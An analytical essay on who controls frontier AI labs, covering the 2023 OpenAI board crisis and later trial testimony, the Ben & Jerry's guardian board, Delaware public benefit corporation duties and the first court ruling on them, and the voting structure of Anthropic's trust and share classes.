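On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They also had money at stake, since the dismissal had cast doubt on a pending sale of employees' shares. Time put OpenAI's value at more than $80 billion. Murati was the first to sign, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier, signed too.

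By Wednesday the board had given in. Altman became chief executive again, though he did not regain his board seat until March 2024. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the new board.

### What the trial added

Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit made those two explanations harder to separate.

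Toner testified that the cause was a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single incident, Fortune (2026) reports. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026).

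Directors can't supervise safety if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews, whether or not they are worried about a particular model, so the board may have been protecting the mission when it acted on a lack of trust. But this evidence comes largely from people who had fallen out with Altman, and the court never ruled on whether they were right about him, because Musk had sued too late.

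The testimony also shows that the directors had collected evidence for months without making sure that their interim chief executive would defend the decision. By some accounts, Murati had supplied much of the material against Altman, yet she told the board she would serve only if it could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized the dismissal.

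Murati gave a different account, saying that her complaints were about management, she had wanted Altman to stay, and she had asked the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her fear of the company "completely blowing up". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got a clear explanation either, and called the directors' conduct "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

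### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier company, Ben & Jerry's, where guardians of this kind could override investors on a mission sharply at odds with profit. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left it with an independent board. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, and the other nine went to independent directors, whom only their fellow independent directors could dismiss. The board could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, but Unilever chose the chief executive, to whom all the staff reported.

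This arrangement worked without an open fight for two decades. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Vermont and that Unilever kept the factory open.

The peace ended in a conflict over Israel, where a businessman, Avi Zinger, had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream since the late 1980s. He also sold it in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in those territories were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The independent directors publicly objected that they had not agreed to that promise.

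The two positions were hard to reconcile because Israeli law bars a company that sells in Israel from refusing customers based on where they live. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel, and Zinger sued.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors tried to end the licence of the businessman who sold its ice cream in Israel and the Palestinian territories. In June 2022, Unilever, the parent company, settled with him by transferring the rights to sell it there permanently under its Hebrew and Arabic names, which made him the owner of the local business. The directors sued Unilever that July, settled in December, and sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the December settlement.

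Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, in December 2025. The new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Only Magnum's two appointees remained, and the former directors went to court to challenge the changes.

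### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter use both cases to argue that guardians can be worse than useless. Guardians answer only to themselves, and it is hard to reward them for doing well at a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. If they cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement has arguably worked as intended, but if they hurt both investors and the mission, it has clearly failed. Fried and Reiter think it failed in this way at both companies. Ben & Jerry's ice cream stayed on sale in the places its directors wanted it to leave, and Altman stayed at OpenAI while people who cared about safety left.

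They have identified a real danger, but their evidence that it came about is weaker than their account suggests.

The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to separate from the company's other troubles. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite blamed rising commodity prices. New York's state pension fund sold $111 million of stock, less than 0.1% of Unilever's value. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster, but those who held on did extremely well.

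The harm to the mission is disputable too. Fried and Reiter count Murati among the most safety-minded people to leave OpenAI, though she described her own concerns as "completely management related". Sutskever is a better example, but he had spent a year trying to remove his boss and might have left eventually even if the board had done nothing. He then founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and it is unclear whether that is bad for humanity. The Ben & Jerry's directors also won concessions for their cause. In the 2022 settlement and a later amendment, Unilever promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers, and to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The two sides later fought over both promises.

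The directors' motives also matter, because if they dismissed Altman for misleading them, they did something an ordinary board might do. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they can't be sure why either board acted, but reply that the damage followed regardless. They doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either crisis. That is plausible, because such directors would probably have consulted Microsoft first. Because the company was growing so fast, they might also have kept a chief executive they did not trust.

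Two crises can't show how often guardians fail. Ben & Jerry's had independent directors for 25 years and OpenAI has combined guardians with investors for seven, which makes two public crises in about 32 years. When guardians succeed, they usually do so quietly, as when a manager drops a plan because the board would object, and outsiders hear about almost none of these cases. They know about the factory in Vermont mainly because the Ben & Jerry's board mentioned it in a lawsuit years later. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

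### The older worry

Most critics have feared that guardians would do too little. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) point out that a lab under nonprofit control must compete for money and engineers with companies that can offer more of both. To keep up, it has to behave more like those companies, which weakens the case for its unusual structure. In the year after Altman's return, they write, OpenAI came to look more like an ordinary technology company, and many insiders thought it was neglecting its safety commitments. Jan Leike, one of its safety leaders, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

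The two worries are compatible. Guardians who use a drastic power and fail are likely to lose their seats to people less inclined to use it. Fried and Reiter themselves expect OpenAI's current directors to be restrained for now, partly because the directors know that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But they think the risk will grow again over decades as directors and circumstances change.

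### When using control destroys its value

The right to dismiss a chief executive is useful only if the company is still worth controlling afterwards. Suppose the directors score outcomes by how well they serve the mission. Keeping the chief executive scores 50, replacing him smoothly scores 80, and losing nearly all the staff to Microsoft scores 10. If the chance of a mass departure is q, the expected score of a dismissal is

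80(1 − q) + 10q = 80 − 70q

This is better than 50 only if q is below 3/7, or about 43%. The scores are invented, but they show how the directors could have been right to act on Friday and right to give in by Wednesday. Their legal power was the same on both days, but the staff had become more likely to leave. Microsoft raised that chance by offering everyone a job, and the letter raised it further by showing each employee that colleagues were ready to go.

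Microsoft's offer also let the staff threaten to continue the same work together at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. If they had instead scattered and the work had stopped, a director who feared that OpenAI was being reckless might have scored that outcome at 60. By that score, dismissing Altman would have been better than keeping him however many people left, and in that sense destroying the company could have served the mission.

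Something similar happened at Ben & Jerry's. The directors could object to a licence, so Unilever moved the Israeli business out of their control. In both cases, the guardians controlled an organisation but could not keep what they cared about inside it.

A large investor who dismissed a popular chief executive could promise the staff bonuses or put in enough cash to reassure customers. OpenAI's directors had no comparable funds when they dismissed Sam Altman, and the investors who did wanted him back.

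A lab may depend less on its staff as it grows. Microsoft could plausibly absorb 700 people in a week, but not several thousand, and staff who leave a lab can't take its data centres with them. This might not help the guardians, though, because if computing power is the scarce asset, a supplier who threatens to withhold it could have as much influence as the staff had in 2023.

### Was it just badly done?

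A more hopeful reading is that the board had enough power but used it clumsily. The board gave no examples of dishonesty, surprised its largest investor and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Employees who had not heard the evidence had little reason to side with four directors against a leader they liked.

The behaviour of the two best-informed insiders counts against this. Sutskever had written the case against Altman, and Murati had contributed to it, yet both signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to save the company from destruction. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Neither needed more facts about Altman, but both expected everyone else to leave, and anyone who expected that had reason to want him back, whether or not the accusations were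 true.

But a better explanation on Friday might have stopped that expectation from forming. If a third of the staff had publicly supported the board or waited, the threat of a mass departure would have been less credible. Preparation and dependence on staff both mattered, and we can't tell from one episode which mattered more.

### Designs that might change the balance

A lab could require its guardians to give reasons before a dismissal takes effect, at least in confidence to senior staff and major investors. The guardians would then have to test their case on people who know the company, but the chief executive would have time to organise resistance, which Altman did in a weekend. The board could instead prepare in secret and publish its evidence with its decision. Witnesses who still worked for the company might then refuse to help, so the board would need to protect them.

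A **succession plan** requires fewer resources and has fewer drawbacks. Before voting, the guardians would need a named successor who had seen the evidence and agreed to defend the decision to the staff. If the directors had asked Murati for that commitment and she had refused, they would have learned privately on Thursday that they lacked her support, instead of finding out publicly by Monday. A plan can't bind people who change their minds, but it can show guardians that they have no support before they put the company at risk.

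**Staff consent** would turn the employees' informal veto into a formal one. For example, a new chief executive might need to win the approval of half the staff in a secret ballot within 60 days. Guardians who won the vote would have much more authority than OpenAI's directors did, and a boss who might return wouldn't learn how each employee voted. But employees who hold stock might vote to protect its price. A lab might get most of the benefit by consulting a few senior researchers in advance, without giving anyone a veto.

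Graduated powers look the most promising. Guardians who distrust an executive's account could order an outside investigation, demand direct access to test results, delay a release, or put the executive on leave. Few engineers would quit over a six-week delay to a model. OpenAI's directors could legally have tried most of these steps in 2023, since they controlled the company. Writing them into the rules in advance would still help, because staff and investors would see a delay as normal procedure rather than the start of a coup. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee now has this kind of power over releases.

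Graduated powers work badly against someone who hides information the guardians need. They also give investors time to press for the guardians' removal, or to use a legal right to end their authority, like the one Anthropic's stockholders have.

Guardians would also benefit from outside support. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators, employees or AI safety organisations might each appoint a few directors. Each of these directors would then have an institution to defend them when executives and investors called the board reckless. The attorneys general of Delaware and California later showed that an outside authority could resist investors, but no comparable authority publicly backed the four directors in November 2023.

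### What another confrontation could settle

| Future event | Reading it would favour |
|---|---|
| Guardians publish good evidence and have a committed successor, but the staff still force them to reverse | Dependence on staff and capital defeats formal control |
| Guardians prepare just as well, and most of the staff stay | The 2023 board failed largely through poor preparation |
| Guardians block a release, a rival hires the team and releases something less safe | Guardians can do too much |
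| A lab's own tests show a serious danger, and its guardians knew but did nothing | Guardians do too little |

The first two events would be most informative if the employees again had a lot of stock at stake and a rival again offered them jobs. A dismissal that nobody opposed would show very little about whether formal control can survive resistance.

Quiet interventions would still be missing from the evidence. A lab could publish a yearly list, delayed to protect secrets, of the decisions its guardians had stopped or changed and what the lab gave up each time. If guardians had repeatedly delayed valuable models and kept their seats and staff, the two crises Fried and Reiter discuss would look less typical. An empty list would be harder to interpret, because executives may avoid proposing what they know the guardians would refuse. Outsiders would need to see the safety warnings from the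 same years to tell whether the guardians had deterred bad decisions or ignored them.

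## Whether a public benefit duty binds a lab

OpenAI's directors controlled the company in 2023 but could not sustain their decision to fire Sam Altman. A legal duty might protect the public without changing who controls a lab, if it required the lab's directors to look after the people its models could harm. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, which imposes roughly this duty. The law clearly lets their directors give up profit for the public's sake, but it is doubtful whether anyone can force them to.

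### What directors must do

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit, but it does not specify how much weight each should get.

In the earlier example of a risky release, the owners expected to gain $4.9 billion and the victims to lose $15 billion. Suppose users would also gain $8 billion beyond what they pay. Two boards could then make opposite decisions and both say they had balanced the three interests. A board that counted everyone's dollars equally would find a net loss of $2.1 billion and hold the model back, while one that counted the owners' dollars double would find a net gain of $2.8 billion and release it.

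A court would probably accept either decision. Directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is met if any sensible person could have approved the decision.

A director who owns the company's stock can also count as "disinterested", because owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would at an ordinary company. A director who owned 1% of the lab in the example would expect to make $49 million from the release, and could usually still vote on it as a disinterested director.

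Directors who fail to balance the interests would rarely owe damages. Delaware companies commonly excuse their directors from damages for carelessness, though they can't excuse bad faith or disloyalty. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. A lab could therefore easily strengthen the duty by writing into its charter that ignoring the public is disloyal.

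Members of the public cannot enforce the duty. Directors owe no duty to someone just because the company's conduct affects them or they would gain from its stated benefit. Someone whose bank account an AI agent emptied might be able to sue the lab for the money, as they could sue any company, but they could not sue over the directors' failure to consider people like them. A state attorney general can hold a charity's directors to account, but the PBC statute gives no official that role.

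The board must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The report must include objectives, standards for measuring progress, facts and an assessment, but the board chooses the objectives and standards. A lab could measure its benefit to humanity by how many people use its free chatbot or how many dangerous models it held back. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

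### Leaving the form

A company can stop being a PBC. Stockholders once had to approve this by a two-thirds vote, and Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required. Delaware removed the special vote in 2020. A PBC can now give up its status the way other companies change their charters, which normally takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the voting power, though a charter can require a larger majority.

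The duty therefore lasts about as long as the people in control want it to. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, so under the ordinary rule public shareholders could neither end its PBC status nor stop the founders from ending it. OpenAI's nonprofit parent must approve any change to the company's mission clause.

A PBC can also reword its stated benefit while remaining a PBC. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, points to charter documents that another researcher obtained from Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's stated purpose was to develop advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings are so broad that it is hard to think of a decision the change would affect, but a lab could make a larger change by the same procedure.

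xAI gave up its status altogether. Elon Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. By May 2024 xAI had dropped the status without announcing it, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. In 2025 Fan and Nguyen still attributed xAI's structure, like Anthropic's, to concerns about AI safety.

SpaceX now owns xAI. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus describes the "Unhinged" voice mode of xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a way to give users more flexibility and control (Gadinis, 2026). A benefit corporation might have released the same product. But xAI's example shows that when one person controls a lab, its benefit status depends on that person's continued support.

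### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a private public benefit corporation (PBC), the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At a listed PBC, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware company face no minimum when they sue on the company's behalf, according to H2O, a platform for open legal textbooks.

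Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

| Company | Approximate value | Stock needed to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private, April 2026 | $350 billion | $7 billion |
| OpenAI, private, 2026 | $852 billion | $17 billion |
| Anthropic, had it stayed private at its listing value | $1.5 trillion | $30 billion |
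| Anthropic, listed | $1.5 trillion | $2 million, or about 24,100 shares |

Before the listing, hardly anyone outside Anthropic's founders and largest investors could have met the threshold. Now the average employee, whose stock was set to be worth over $40 million, could meet it alone. Employees are also the stockholders most likely to know if the board ignored a warning.

But easier access to court may not lead to many suits. A stockholder with $2 million of stock owns one 750,000th of Anthropic. If she sued and forced the company to give up $10 billion of profit for the public's safety, her stock would lose about $13,000 in value, and her legal bills could reach millions of dollars. Lawyers often finance stockholder suits in return for part of the money they recover, but a suit to make a company more careful may not recover any.

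Someone willing to buy enough shares would face other obstacles. In a suit on the company's behalf, plaintiffs generally must have owned stock when the directors acted. A campaigner who bought 24,100 shares after a reckless release would be too late to bring such a suit over it. Courts are also slow compared with AI labs, which can release a model to millions of people in an afternoon.

### The first ruling

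Stockholders have almost never tested the duty in court. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that directors' treatment of a company's purpose has led to very little public litigation. Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, but its courts gave no direct guidance on the duties of these companies' directors until July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

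The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 MPower was running short of cash and risked breaking the terms of its debt. Two existing lenders offered new financing that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. One of them had placed two people on MPower's board, so the board left the decision to a committee of independent directors, which looked for other offers before accepting the lenders' offer.

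Some stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have looked harder for a better deal. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price they can reasonably get for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case, holding that PBC directors have no such duty because they must balance that price against the other two interests.

The ruling was a victory for the PBC form, but the plaintiffs wanted more money for stockholders rather than more protection for the public. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the plaintiffs did not challenge how the committee had weighed the other interests. The plaintiffs also conceded that its members were independent. Cook therefore never had to decide what would happen to directors who neglected the public. Law360's *Del.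 Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* reports that the transaction he protected gave two hedge funds control of a public benefit corporation.

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reads the ruling to mean that PBC directors "can and must balance" the three interests. The case is good evidence that directors can do so but little evidence that they must, since nobody has yet won a ruling against directors who failed to.

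The duty might still influence directors who are never sued, but little research has measured whether PBCs treat outsiders better than similar ordinary companies do. Too few PBCs are publicly traded for a convincing comparison. Weil, another law firm, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be. Companies that choose the form may also have cared more about the public to begin with.

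A company that converts to a PBC after years of operating offers a fairer test. The software company Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Researchers could compare its conduct before and after 2021 with that of rivals that didn't convert. But Veeva is far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and its products are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

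### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic states its balancing duty on the cover of its prospectus. In a letter at the front, the founders write that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis).

The letter is evidence that Anthropic has given up money for safety at least once, though the company may eventually recover some of it from customers who trust it more as a result. The letter doesn't oblige the company to do the same again. Its main legal effect may be on investors, who can hardly claim later that they weren't warned. It gives no new rights to people who own no stock.

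Mowshowitz thinks the filing overall plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads it as saying that the company would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Directors who believed this could argue that hurrying was best for humanity as well as for stockholders, because delay would leave less careful labs in front. A duty to balance interests does little to constrain directors who think those interests all favor the same decision.

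OpenAI's rule for safety and security decisions is stricter, because its directors may consider only the mission and not stockholders' returns. In the example with users added, they would have to leave out the owners' $4.9 billion, so they would find a net loss of $7 billion and hold the model back. Two attorneys general can enforce the rule, because OpenAI accepted it as a condition of its agreements with them.

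Even under this rule, directors could still consider profit by treating it as a means to the mission. An OpenAI director could argue that the mission needs money and that delaying a release would lose the company its next funding round. Still, it is harder to justify a release without mentioning returns than to call it a reasonable balance of interests.

### What defenders say

Defenders of the public benefit corporation (PBC) can point first to the protection it gives directors who turn down money, though this adds little for everyday decisions. Courts rarely second-guess any board that acts carefully and without conflicts of interest, so a lab that is an ordinary corporation could delay a model and say it was protecting its reputation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that some scholars call PBCs nearly redundant for this reason.

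The difference is larger when someone wants to buy the company. Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors had to sell to Elon Musk, even if they thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have refused. A lab's directors would face the same problem if a bidder offered twice the market price and planned to drop the lab's safeguards.

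The form may also help counter what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to lose their social commitments over time. One cause they identify is that directors think the law obliges them to maximise profit, even where it gives them more freedom. It is harder for a PBC's directors to believe this or use it as an excuse.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* replies that PBC status addresses the wrong threat, shareholder lawsuits. The pressure on a lab to make money comes largely from scarce engineers and large technology companies that hold stakes in its profits. Without suing, the engineers can leave and the companies can withhold what the lab needs. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft applied similar pressure in 2023.

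Another argument is that PBC status is a signal that may help a lab recruit researchers who worry about AI and attract banks and insurers that want a cautious supplier. But the form is easy to adopt, and xAI adopted it too. The signal would be more convincing if a lab needed an outsider's consent to give up PBC status, or if its charter made neglecting the public a breach of the duty of loyalty.

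The most persuasive defence is that the duty makes other safeguards work better. Suppose trustees elect directors who want to protect the public, and those directors refuse a profitable release purely to protect strangers. Stockholders at an ordinary company could argue that the directors had no right to do that with the company's money, but at a public benefit corporation the statute gives the directors a good defence. This is a reason to have both the trustees and the duty, and anyone who relies on it accepts that the duty isn't enough alone.

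### What a court would have to hold

To settle the matter, a court would need a case with different facts from MPower's. For example, a stockholder might sue a lab's directors for ignoring the public after they released a model without reading test results that showed it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The court could hold that directors are not "informed" unless they have looked into harm to outsiders as well as financial return. That would be a modest step, and Greco and Guarnera already advise boards to inform themselves about all three interests and record in their minutes that they did so. It would bind labs to a procedure, in which directors would have to read the test results but could still release the model.

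A court could bind directors to a result only by finding that they broke their duty by giving the public too little weight, even though they were informed and disinterested, and ordering them to withdraw the model. Cook's ruling makes this unlikely because he interpreted the sound-judgment test as a ban on corporate waste, a standard that directors almost never fail. Such an order would probably require Delaware's Supreme Court to read the statute differently.

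Cook left open a stricter test for sales of control, in which a court would ask whether the directors had balanced competing interests reasonably. If a court used that test to block a sale because the buyer would endanger the public, the duty would bind the lab in at least one of its most important decisions.

If the stockholder showed that the directors had never discussed the danger and the court still ruled for them, the duty to balance would be little more than permission to balance.

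## Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders relied on a public benefit duty and also let a trust choose most of the directors who have to carry it out. When the company listed in November 2026, the founders kept just over half of the general stockholder vote, and employees gained votes on a few matters. Stokel-Walker asks who can say no when the mission and the business conflict. The answer depends on the decision, on whether every board seat is filled, and on one director whom the employees may be able to protect.

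### The trust as its designers planned it

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than public benefit status. Under that status alone, stockholders still elect the directors and may vote out one who protects the public at stockholders' expense. Having trustees choose directors on the public's behalf would remove that threat.

The original plan provided for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They would serve one-year terms, choose their own successors, and hold Class T stock, a special class that elects directors. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors and, in stages, gain the power to elect three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

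Anthropic also had to warn the trustees before it took certain major steps. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. A warning is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

The designers treated the trust as an experiment and allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

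### What outsiders could not read

Early critics focused on how stockholders could escape the trust's control. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. If the required majority was low, trustees could keep their power only by keeping investors happy. One commenter distinguished a trust that is ineffective by design from one that looks sound but fails in practice, and complained that critics rarely proposed a better structure.

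The critic then got the company's charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the charter set voting thresholds for changing the trust's powers. The critic was somewhat reassured to find nothing worse, but kept the original concerns.

Anthropic has amended the charter since then. The September 2026 version, which loops read, had no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent and large majorities of several classes. Any power to end the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement that the trustees had apparently signed, and that might have limited whom they could appoint, was also private.

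Under older versions of the charter, certain matters listed in another private agreement needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred stockholders. The trust's appointees could therefore have held a majority of the board, with three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), and still been unable to decide those matters by themselves. The rule was gone by September 2026, but it shows why outsiders wanted to see the agreements as well as a count of seats.

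On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Wall Street Journal's Theo Francis still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. His article appeared in German in Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

### Five classes of stock

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the classes, and Lichtenberg adds several details.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on earnings | Votes |
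|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which also elects the other directors |
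| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few specified matters |

Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for charity and other work that supports its mission. Those shares have no votes, so they give whoever runs the fund no control over the company.

The trust's power and the founders' power apply to different votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they can't be added together like percentages of the same thing. On a board of seven, the trust chooses four directors and the founders' share normally decides the other three.

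### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority vote how to use the Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and chair of the board, would need the votes of two of the other five founders.

If the founders can't form a majority, their votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders decide the matter. For example, if Class A holders split 60–40 in favour of a resolution, the founders' 50.1% would split the same way, and the resolution would pass with 60% of the total. Such a deadlock should be rare while all seven founders take part, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. It becomes more likely if one founder abstains or leaves.

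The founders keep 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues more stock or a founder leaves. They lose this control only if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that three founders would also have to keep a minimum number of shares. The minimum appears to be very low, since Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98% of their stock and still have a say.

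If three founders remained, two of them could direct the share. Each founder began with about 240 million shares, so those two might own as little as 4.8 million each, or about 0.05% of the company together, and still decide most stockholder votes.

The founders may also choose to end their control ten years after the listing, according to a TechCrunch report that 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) summarises. Their control would not end automatically, as it would under an ordinary sunset clause.

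### The director employees can protect

The same report describes a check on the trust's power over one of its four directors, the "designated" director. When the trustees appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees. The Information had reported in September that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues, and this seems to be the most important one.

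The check covers one seat, but that seat determines the majority because the trustees have three other dependable seats and the founders have three. If employees reject the trustees' candidate, or keep a designated director whom the trustees want to replace, the trustees may lose the fourth vote they need to overrule management. This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

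The founders cannot call this vote by themselves, because the nominating committee has to object first. But Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the exchange doesn't require that committee to be independent of management. Anthropic could still fill it with independent directors, in which case the founders would have to persuade people they had not chosen before employees got a say.

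A formal employee vote could show Anthropic's trustees whether employees support a disputed director without putting the whole company at risk, as a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI can. But it also gives trustees a reason to choose a designated director whom employees already like, and that may be someone less inclined to hold back a profitable model.

### Three decisions on a board of seven

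In late October 2026 the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was empty. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Preferred stockholders elected Razavi before the listing, but the founders' share now controls elections for that seat.

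To show how much formal power each group has, the cases below assume that directors side with whoever chose them. Real directors often don't, and they owe duties to the company rather than to the people who elected them.

Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. It is unclear whether that rule survived the listing, so the results differ in the last two columns.

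| Decision | All seven seats filled | One trust seat empty, nobody breaks ties | One trust seat empty, chief executive breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust's directors try to dismiss the chief executive | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–3, but passes 3–2 if he leaves the meeting | The same, because he has a conflict |
| Trust's directors try to stop a release | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–3 | Fails |
| Founders' directors propose to reword the mission | Fails 3–4 | Fails 3–3 | Passes, and the founders' share can then approve it |

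**Removing the chief executive** is the trust's strongest power when its seats are full. The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but four directors who agreed with them could. The founders couldn't remove those directors in response, because only the trust can, but they could keep Amodei on the board, where he would have one of seven votes and a great deal of influence over staff.

With one trust seat empty, the result of a vote to dismiss Amodei might depend on whether he stayed in the meeting, because Delaware's usual rule requires a majority of the directors present. Three votes would be enough if he left, since five directors would remain, but not if he stayed and abstained, since three is only half of six.

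The trustees could try to fill the empty seat first. If it was the designated seat, the nominating committee could send their choice to the employees, who would probably realize why the trustees were hurrying.

**Blocking a model release** is harder for the trustees. Popular AI notes that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Francis's article says they can block important decisions, but they would have to do most of that through directors. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

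A tied board vote usually helps whoever prefers what would happen without a vote. If management may release a model unless the board objects, a 3–3 vote lets the release go ahead. If the board already requires its approval for releases, the same vote blocks the release, unless the chief executive can break the tie. Anthropic's directors could therefore strengthen their control over releases by adopting an approval rule in advance, without changing who sits on the board.

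Replacing a director who sides with management would take time even without an employee vote. A new director would have to read the test results and might reach the same conclusion as the old one.

Amending the charter normally requires approval from both the board and a stockholder majority. When all seats are full, the trust's directors can refuse to propose an amendment, and the founders can vote it down. The public's votes matter only if the founders can't form a majority or the charter requires more than 50.1% of the vote.

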